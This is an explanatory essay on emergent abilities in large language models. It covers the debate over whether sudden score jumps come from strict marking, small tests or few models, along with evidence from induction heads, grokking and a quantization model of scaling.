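The often-quoted figure of 137 emergent abilities comes from Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The list consists of 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 subjects from the 57-subject exam, 7 tasks from other papers, and 12 prompting or training methods that helped only models above a certain size.

To choose the BIG-bench tasks, two of the survey's co-authors sorted 210 tasks by hand according to their results. Wei and colleagues admitted that deciding which scores counted as near chance was partly a matter of judgement, and they published all the labels. They classed about a third of the tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy or unrelated to model size.

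Modified arithmetic is listed as emergent, five versions of "simple arithmetic" as improving smoothly, and multistep arithmetic as flat, so calling arithmetic an emergent ability is misleading without specifying the problems. The team found no clear pattern in the kinds of task that were emergent. Tasks involving analogies or emotions were often emergent, while tasks labelled as logical reasoning were not especially often so.

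Most of the entries depend on very little data. Of the 118 entries from BIG-bench and the exam, 92 first appeared in the largest model of a family, so only one model in that family scored above chance. Some tests were also short, such as BIG-bench's logical arguments task, which has 32 questions. On a four-option test of that length, a model that guesses will score at least nine points above or below 25 percent about three times in ten.

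### Methods that helped only larger models

In January 2022, Jason Wei and other Google researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting. The examples in the prompt show the working as well as the answer, which leads the model to write out its own steps before it answers. The method raised the largest PaLM model's score on a set of school word problems from 18 to 57 percent. Small models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense.

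Wei and colleagues report that, with LaMDA, this method did better than ordinary prompting only from 68 billion parameters, or about 10^23 FLOP. They found a similar pattern for instruction tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on tasks phrased as instructions. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at following new instructions and helped only the largest models.

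A related method, training models to write down the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition, helped from about 40 million parameters and 9 × 10^19 FLOP. Chain-of-thought prompting needed about 1,500 times as much compute before it helped. The two methods were tested on different tasks, and the first used further training while chain-of-thought prompting used only a few examples in the prompt, so we can't attribute the difference to either factor alone. But the results show that there was no single minimum model size for writing out the working to help.

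### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Researchers who extrapolate from small models can also overestimate how well larger ones will perform. Wei and colleagues list five BIG-bench tasks on which performance fell as models grew. Four test for social bias, and the fifth involves recommending films.

TruthfulQA first became known because larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common falsehoods on it, perhaps because they had learned more of what people write, including the myths. The largest Gopher model later did well on a multiple-choice version. Since both the model family and the question format had changed, this doesn't show that more scale alone would have reversed the trend.

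The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse, and its organisers picked eleven winners. One winning task was to complete a famous saying with an unusual last word. Larger models had memorised the saying better and were more likely to end it with its usual word.

Google researchers then tried the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had used five times the compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, improved on one, and fell and then rose on six, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. The U shape may occur because medium-sized models learn to respond to something distracting, such as the familiar ending, and only larger ones also learn to ignore it. On those six tasks, a forecast based only on the small and medium models would have wrongly predicted that performance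 would keep falling.

### Few models and a logarithmic axis

Language models cost a lot to train, so the graphs have few points. PaLM came in three sizes, and Gopher and Chinchilla in four. The graphs also generally show only one training run per size. Two models of the same size can end up with somewhat different abilities because they start from different random parameters, and researchers can't measure that variation from a single run.

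Models in the same family sometimes differed in more than size. Google trained the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA on 132 billion tokens and the largest, 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on 674 billion. If the larger model gains an ability, the extra parameters or the extra training data might be responsible.

The logarithmic axis can make steady growth look sudden. If a score rose in direct proportion to training compute and reached 80 percent with the largest GPT-3, the 13-billion-parameter model would score 6 percent and the 2.7-billion-parameter model about 1 percent. The real scores for three-digit addition were close to this, at 8 percent and under 1 percent. These results lie close to a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one they stay near zero and then rise sharply.

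A logarithmic axis makes sense because developers increase compute by multiples and scaling laws describe how each multiple changes the loss. But a rise that looks sharp on a logarithmic axis may not look sharp on a linear one. Two-digit addition doesn't fit the proportional pattern, because the 13-billion-parameter model already got about half of those problems right.

### How the thresholds fell

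The original survey contained evidence against fixed thresholds. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both had more parameters and used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM's training text might have been better, with more code and more languages, or that splitting numbers into single digits helped. Testing each difference separately would have cost too much. They also noted that another team had soon got instruction tuning to work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

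Small models have since become much better at arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B answered every simple addition and subtraction problem correctly without any fine-tuning for arithmetic. Under the same conditions, OLMo 2 7B got at least 99 percent right and Gemma 2 9B at least 98.5 percent. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version had failed half of its two-digit sums, although OpenAI used different problems.

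Small models like these can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the compute used for the largest GPT-3. Training OLMo 2 7B took about 4 trillion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half the compute used for the largest GPT-3 but seven times that used for the 13-billion-parameter version. The number of parameters needed for simple sums has clearly fallen, but these models don't show a comparable fall in training compute.

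Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one. Distillation has also reduced the size a model needs to be before writing out its reasoning helps it solve problems. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on worked answers from its much larger R1 model. DeepSeek reported that the small model solved 84 percent of 500 competition problems by writing out its reasoning. In 2022, Google's researchers had needed a model about 45 times that size before written reasoning helped at all with school word problems. But DeepSeek's small model learned from a large one, so this doesn't show that the company could have reached the same result without training a large model first.

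Training on one narrow task can lower the threshold further. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to split numbers into digits before adding or subtracting. Although GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion parameters, Calculon did very well on four- and five-digit problems, on which GPT-3 had done poorly. Showing GPT-3 the same procedure in its prompt made its results worse, so the fine-tuning seems to have been essential.

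A narrowly trained model may have learned less than its score suggests. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022), researchers trained DeBERTa, a small Microsoft model, on 1,000 additions of numbers with up to five digits. It solved nearly all problems of that length but none of the longer ones, though a person who had learned to add could solve both.

GPT-3's smaller versions had almost no ability to add three-digit numbers. But a model doesn't need 13 billion parameters to start adding them, or 68 billion to benefit from writing out its reasoning, as someone might have concluded in 2022. Likewise, if developers first find a dangerous ability in a very large model, they can't assume that smaller models will remain without it.

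## Can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

The graphs from 2022 show jumps in test scores, and a score depends partly on how researchers mark the answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that strict marking had produced many of the jumps while the models improved steadily. They used "emergent" only for gains that are both sharp and unpredictable, and they did not dispute that larger models do better on these tests.

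### All-or-nothing marking

Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long. (L stood for the loss in earlier formulas, but here it means length.) If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a mistake in one token has no effect on the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is

p × p × ... × p = p^L

Exact match, the scoring rule that OpenAI used for GPT-3's sums, gives credit only for a completely correct answer, so p^L is the score we should expect. The average number of correct tokens is L × p. For a ten-token answer, the two measures compare like this:

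| Chance of getting each token right | Correct tokens out of 10, on average | Whole answer right (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90 |

The number of correct tokens rises in a straight line with p, but the exact-match score hardly moves at first. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might think the weaker models couldn't do the task at all, although they got at least half of the tokens right on average. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, explained in a news article that under this kind of marking, a sum off by one digit scores no better than one off by a billion digits.

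Schaeffer and colleagues used the loss to connect p with model size. A loss of 0.1 per token corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, so the exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is e^(−L × loss). They assumed that the loss falls along a power law as the number of parameters grows. In an invented example, the loss on the answer's tokens is 0.8 for a model with 100 million parameters and halves with each tenfold increase in parameters. Across five models, from 100 million to a trillion parameters, p rises from 0.45 to 0.67, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.95. The exact-match score for ten tokens rises from 0.03 percent to 1.8, 14, 37 and 61 percent.

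In this formula, longer answers delay the rise in the exact-match score but don't make it faster. For the score to go from 1 percent to 50 percent, the loss on the answer's tokens has to fall to about 15 percent of its earlier value, whether the answer has 5 tokens or 500. In the invented example, that reduction takes a model more than 500 times larger.

GPT-3 improved much faster than that. It went from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition while its parameters increased 13.5-fold. If the formula holds, its loss on those answers fell to about one eleventh of its earlier value. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the same increase in parameters would cut the penalty for limited size only to about two-fifths of its earlier value. So strict marking can explain why nobody noticed the early progress, but not why GPT-3 improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.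 In slides on the mirage paper, the ReFORM Reading Group at Stanford (2026) drew an almost vertical curve from the same formula, but only by setting the exponent to 10. With that exponent, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss about a thousandfold, far more than in any published scaling law.

Multiple-choice marking can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. It gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. If the model is close to even on many questions, small changes in probability can change its marks on many of them at once. Raising the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 would improve the Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.24. For a question with two options, this score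 is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option.

### How many questions a test needs

Short tests make weak abilities look like no ability. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1 percent, so a model that can answer one question in a thousand will usually score zero. The chance that it gets all n questions wrong is 0.999^n, which is 90 percent for 100 questions. The chance falls to 27 percent for the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and to 14 percent for the 2,000 problems in each of OpenAI's arithmetic tests.

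We need 2,995 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer from this model, because that is the smallest n for which 0.999^n is below 0.05. The number of questions is roughly three divided by the success rate, so we would need about 30,000 for a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries.

One correct answer shows only that the success rate is above zero. Measuring the rate takes more successes, because the typical random error in a count is about its square root. With 25 successes, the error is about 5, or one-fifth of the count. If a model succeeds once per thousand questions, getting 25 successes takes about 25,000 questions.

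Small gains are also hard to detect on multiple-choice tests, because a model can score about 25 percent by guessing on questions with four options. A score of 26 percent is barely better. A test needs about 7,500 such questions before a gap of one percentage point is twice the typical random error. The 57-subject exam has 14,042, which is enough, but many BIG-bench tasks are far too short. Exam tests are also harder to lengthen than arithmetic tests, because people have to write the new questions, while researchers can generate unlimited sums.

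### Three tests on real models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They had each version multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They marked the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then jumped as the models got larger. They also counted how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, a measure called token edit distance. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

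When the team generated more problems, every version did better than chance on both tasks, even under exact match. Scores also fell as answers got longer, roughly in line with p^L.

Four models give little basis for judging whether a curve is smooth. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, and the team could not test the 13-billion-parameter version, where Wei and colleagues had seen arithmetic begin to improve. Partial credit can also reward something other than the skill being tested. A model that has learned to add only the leading digits will need fewer corrections than one that answers at random, even though it still can't carry a 1.

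The team could not query the other models with reported jumps, so they used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if a family of models really gained an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. But judged by the benchmark's own breakthrough score, at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed a possible jump. In the list of tasks that Wei's team had labelled by hand, jumps appeared under only 4 rules, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps.

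That percentage would be more informative with a count of how often BIG-bench uses each rule. If those two rules cover most of the tasks, they would account for most of the jumps even if the marking did not cause them. Rescoring the same task with a different rule avoids this problem. BIG-bench includes the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so the team could rescore them. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to jump under multiple-choice marking, the jumps disappeared when the team calculated Brier scores instead.

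They also warned that some jumps could appear by chance, because researchers have so many combinations to look through. About 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models make some 88,000 combinations, not the roughly one million given in the paper.

Finally, the team tried to create jumps on purpose. They knew of no reports of sudden abilities in image models, and Stanford HAI's article explains that researchers in that field don't use such harsh marking. The team trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the team counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that recognise handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying several characters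 in a row correctly.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one did so in any particular case from 2022. In their preprint of May 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, they more cautiously called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and said that language models might still have real ones. A section heading in the Stanford HAI article, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", goes well beyond either version.

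### When only the whole answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps disappear when answers can earn partial credit, but he thought the jumps still mattered. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary.

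Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made a similar point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* with the example of an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply. If the jump heights have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, an athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle about 2 percent of the time, and one who averages 110 centimetres clears it about 98 percent. The gradual improvement completely explains the steep rise, but the athlete has still gained the ability to clear the hurdle.

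Many useful tasks consist of steps that all have to succeed. If a model carries out each step of a ten-step task correctly 70 percent of the time, it completes the task about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task about 60 percent of the time. If the task is breaking into a company's network, attacks that once succeeded occasionally now succeed regularly, even though the attacker's skill at each step improved gradually.

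Barak added that before anyone has solved a task, we may not know which steps it breaks down into. A developer might forecast the loss of a model trained with ten times the compute and still be unable to predict which new tasks it will be able to do.

### Finding a smooth score before the jump

Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the jump, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He and his colleagues had found in their original survey that small models' loss on the correct answers was already falling while their scores were still at chance. The falling loss did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

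Schaeffer's team confirmed predictions about how different scoring rules would treat GPT-3 models that OpenAI had already trained. To forecast a jump, someone would instead have to extrapolate p to a model that doesn't exist yet and then convert it into an exact-match score. The conversion magnifies small errors in p. For an answer of 50 tokens, a forecast of p = 0.95 gives a predicted score of 8 percent. If p turns out to be 0.93, the actual score is under 3 percent, and if it is 0.97, the score is 22 percent. In 2024, Schaeffer and other researchers returned to the problem of forecasting.

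*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a fair test. Researchers would fit a curve to a continuous score using only models below the threshold, predict the scale at which the exact-match score should start to rise sharply, and compare that prediction with larger models' results. If the continuous score itself jumped, exact-match marking could not explain the jump.

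Wei also answered people who think the curve would be smooth if we had enough models of intermediate size. He thought this might well be true in theory. But a forecaster who has only the flat part of the curve still cannot tell where it will begin to rise.

### Mistakes that come together

The formula p^L holds only if mistakes in different tokens are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that these mistakes are not independent. They also acknowledge in their appendix that one of their simplifications is not mathematically rigorous.

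A model's exact-match score can depend heavily on how its errors are spread across answers. For example, three hypothetical models could each get nine out of ten tokens right on average, so that p is 0.9, when writing ten-token answers. The first makes its mistakes independently and gets the whole answer right 35 percent of the time. The second gets either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, so it scores 90 percent. The third makes exactly one mistake in every answer, so it scores zero.

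The approximation is reasonable for GPT-3's arithmetic scores, which came close to the formula. It is less safe for long chains of reasoning because, as Barak points out, one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. A model that checks its work may also recover from mistakes that would have ruined a weaker model's answer. If larger models are better at this, their exact-match scores could rise faster than we would expect from p alone.

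A more gradual scoring rule doesn't always remove a jump. Under a continuous rule, small changes in the model's probabilities make only small changes in the score, but if the probabilities change abruptly from one model size to the next, the score will too. Wei's example is a BIG-bench task of transcribing text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss curve for the correct answer bends sharply at a certain scale. On another task, several BIG-bench measures that give partial credit still rose sharply at the same threshold.

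### Tasks that stayed at chance until the loss fell

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) looked for thresholds in a model's loss rather than its size. The team, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained 31 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, split into tokens the same way, and with much the same network design. Three of the models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team tested these three about once every 43 billion tokens during training. The other 28 had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

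Du's team gave the models 12 tests and plotted each score against the loss. Models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model that had trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. When the team plotted the scores against training compute instead, models of different sizes followed different curves on most tests. Elhady and colleagues found that models with equal losses can have different abilities, but the two results don't conflict, because Elhady's team changed the training text and Du's team kept it fixed.

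On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were the 57-subject exam, a similar exam in Chinese, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on them.

The team then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option began to rise only when the loss passed the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues showed that this can happen without the model learning anything about the questions. On a question with four options, their version of the score adds up the squared errors for all four, so lower is better. A model that is always certain of option A gets an average of 1.5, while a model that always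 gives each option a probability of one quarter gets 0.75. Neither does better than guessing on the exam, and the second gets a better Brier score only because it is not overconfident. In Du's experiment, the Brier score did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues calculated the Brier score a model would get by giving every answer equal probability on the four tasks that Schaeffer's team had rescored. Only the largest LaMDA model beat it. The smaller models' smooth improvement could therefore have come from less overconfident guessing, which weakens the LaMDA result. However, Du's team had to infer from the published graph how Schaeffer's team had calculated the scores.

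Other continuous measures have the same problem. Another team found that the probability of correct options rose smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. But Du and colleagues pointed out that the probability of wrong options was rising too, so the models were not necessarily getting better at telling correct options from wrong ones.

Du's team found that scores began to climb once the loss had passed the threshold, but the climb was gradual. They used continuous scores only for the exams, so their results don't rule out steady hidden progress on the word problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so another developer can't use it as a warning level.

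It is also unclear what the models learned at that point. Some researchers think that scores on the 57-subject exam jump when a model learns to answer in the multiple-choice format. That can't fully explain the jump here, because one of the reading tests used a similar format and scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams were harder.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar pattern in much simpler models, which had to recall and continue sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do this after fewer training examples. Models of different sizes generally learned it at about the same loss, although on one measure the smallest model learned it at a somewhat higher loss.

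### Novelty, sharpness and unpredictability

The mirage argument mainly weakens claims that abilities appear suddenly. A jump in the exact-match score doesn't prove that the model itself changed abruptly, because steady improvement can produce the same curve. Anyone who claims a sudden change needs to show it with a suitable continuous score and a large enough test. The jump in the exact-match score is still real for someone who needs the whole answer to be correct.

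The argument gives us reason to doubt that an ability is new on some tasks, but not on others. Every GPT-3 model that Schaeffer's team tested got some sums right, so strictly speaking even the smaller ones could already do those sums, though it would be odd to say that a model can add if it gets one sum in a thousand right. On the exams in Du's study, the models with higher losses did no better than guessing under any of the scores, so the argument gives us no reason to doubt that the ability was new.

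*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads Schaeffer and colleagues' argument as aimed mainly at the claim that new abilities are unpredictable. On this reading, they do not object to strict scoring rules, but if gentler rules make progress predictable, it is a mistake to call the abilities emergent on the grounds that nobody could predict them. This seems a fair account of what they wanted to show, but they only gave a reason to think that forecasts might be possible. A successful forecast, made before anyone had trained the larger model, would refute the claim of unpredictability.

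### Training the same model many times

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times to see how much the results varied, changing only the random choices made in training, such as the starting parameters. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

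At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

The gap between success and failure was real, but a graph with one run per size could still mislead us about the size at which models start to succeed. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing sizes. If we train one model of each size, there is a 57 percent chance of seeing failures below some size and successes from that size up. We might conclude that the ability needs a model at least that large, but if we repeated the experiment, the jump could easily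 come at a different size.

Size still limited what the networks could learn. Networks with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide the team made them. Successful runs appeared abruptly at a certain size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A developer who trained only one network at each size could easily have missed that the smaller ones could already learn the skill.

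Zhao's team also tested real language models, though they lacked the resources to train them from scratch 80 times. They took Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, randomised the last part of the network and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the text, the 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, while the other did at least as well as guessing. The split also appeared in the loss on the answers, but not in the loss on the training text. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions consistently did about as well as guessing or better.

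This is good evidence that not every jump comes from how answers are marked. But the Qwen models differed mostly in whether they had learned to answer in the right format, which is a modest skill. Nobody has trained one of today's largest models hundreds of times to see whether its abilities vary in the same way.

Two newer papers also report jumps under continuous scores. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the probability of the correct token rose sharply, both during training and from one model size to another. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Berti and colleagues, who surveyed the research, think that continuous scores smooth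 out some jumps but leave others, and that progress looks gradual across large populations of models.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump by using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing the solved examples. It also recommends looking inside the network for measures that begin to change before the score does. Researchers have never checked most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list this thoroughly.

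Much of the newer evidence concerns changes during a single training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites several such cases to support its view that marking explains only some of the jumps. An abrupt change during training shows that networks don't always improve gradually. But it doesn't show that the ability depends on size, because a smaller model might make the same change if it trained for longer.

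## Can a network acquire an ability abruptly?

Test scores don't show what changes inside a network, so some researchers have tracked networks' inner workings during training. Most of their evidence concerns one network at successive points in training, whereas the graphs from 2022 compare finished models of different sizes. If every model in a family changes abruptly after the same amount of text, the change causes no jump between sizes. But if a skill appears only once the loss falls to a certain level, as Du and colleagues found for some exams, a large model may reach that level before its training ends while a small one doesn't.

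### How induction heads form

Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of network with a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) follows 34 transformers through training to study one kind of head, which continues patterns already in the text.

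Suppose a model has read "The Dursleys" once, as the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", and has now reached "The Durs" for the second time. It can complete the name in three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The first "leys" therefore carries a record of "urs".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, "urs", with these records and finds the match at "leys".
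3. The induction head copies "leys" and raises the probability that it comes next.

This works for any repeated sequence, even one made of random tokens that the model never saw in training. It also causes new mistakes. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models got worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

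Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, which is how much a model learns from the text in front of it, by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which the induction heads formed, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability given to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

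The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which learning to add would not do. Since the loss is a continuous measure, strict marking can't explain the bump. But the change was abrupt only compared with the whole training run. For the large models, it took 1 or 2 percent of training, which is still billions of tokens.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the team also altered the networks. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, because the head's second step uses the result of its first. The team modified some networks so that a head could combine information about a token with information about the one before it. One-layer networks then developed in-context learning too, and deeper networks developed it earlier. When the team removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared.

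The evidence for large models is weaker. The team didn't remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training. They also suggested another explanation for the timing. The models may have learned at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would have made both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

The only clear jump between model sizes was from one layer to two. Here, adding parts made a new function possible, as in the task that three units can learn but one can't. Beyond two layers, models of very different sizes had about the same in-context learning score. Induction heads alone therefore can't explain why only the largest GPT-3 could reliably add three-digit numbers after seeing a few examples.

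Researchers have since studied the change in simpler settings. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of small transformers dropped suddenly just as their induction heads formed. Heads in the first layer had been helping with the task directly, but by the end of training, removing their direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the networks had replaced one method with another. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues worked out that the time the change takes in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the change take about four times as long. In this simple case at least, someone could use that rule to predict an abrupt change.

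### Grokking

Some networks memorise their training problems and then, much later, suddenly start solving new ones. Researchers call this grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happened inside one such network.

Nanda's team trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13. The ordinary sum is 126, and 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. The team trained the network on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training problem correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training problems), it began to answer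 nearly all of the others correctly too.

The team found that the network was using trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers means turning by one angle and then the other. To judge a possible answer c to the sum a + b, it calculates

cos(2π × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

Here k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how far one hour turns the hand. The result is 1, the highest possible value, when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer off by one would get 0.998, almost as high. The network avoids this problem by adding up the results for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and an answer off by one gets about −2.

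To check this, the team removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss a lot, while removing all the others lowered it slightly. They then calculated two new measures at earlier points in training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when the network can't use those five. It rises as the network comes to depend on the trigonometric method instead of memorised answers.

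| Epochs | Loss on new problems | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first period, the network memorises answers. In the second, it builds the trigonometric method but still relies partly on memorised answers, so its results show no progress for 8,000 epochs. In the third, it sheds what it had memorised. The team attributes the last two periods to weight decay, a common training technique that keeps pushing the parameters towards zero. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

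This resembles Gwern's idea that a network might switch from memorising sums to adding, but the switch was less sudden than he imagined. It also complicates the debate about scoring rules, because the loss on new problems dropped suddenly even though it is a continuous measure, while another continuous measure changed fairly smoothly. Whether the network learned abruptly depends partly on the measure we use.

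Nanda's team needed the finished network to find the five frequencies, so nobody could have calculated either measure in advance. They also admit they can't predict when the sudden drop will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually find such measures by working backward like this. But theories of grokking have made some successful predictions. According to the same review, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between memorising and a more efficient general method. They predicted that a network could also revert from the general method to memorising, and their experiments confirmed it.

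### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

If networks acquire skills abruptly, it may seem strange that the loss falls so smoothly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that the two can fit together. Their model makes three assumptions. A network either has a skill or doesn't, with nothing in between. It learns the most frequently used skills first. And if we number the skills in that order, the share of predictions that depend on skill number k is

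p_k = k^−(α+1) / Z

The number α is greater than zero and determines how quickly skills become rarer. Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose each prediction depends on exactly one skill. The average loss is b on predictions whose skill the network lacks and a on those whose skill it has. After the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...)

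We can approximate the sum in brackets by the area under the curve x^−(α+1) / Z from n onwards, which is n^−α / (αZ). The part of the loss that training can still remove is therefore

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (αZ) × n^−α

So it is proportional to n^−α, which is a power law like the ones that researchers fit to real models.

For example, if α is 1, skill number k is used in proportion to 1/k², and Z is about 1.645. Suppose learning a skill reduces the loss on its predictions from 3 to 1.

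| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill (percent) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 39 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 1.0012 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned removes about nine-tenths of the average loss remaining above 1. When the network learns the hundredth skill, the typical probability it gives to the correct token jumps from 5 to 37 percent on predictions that need that skill. But the average loss falls by only 0.00012, because so few predictions need it.

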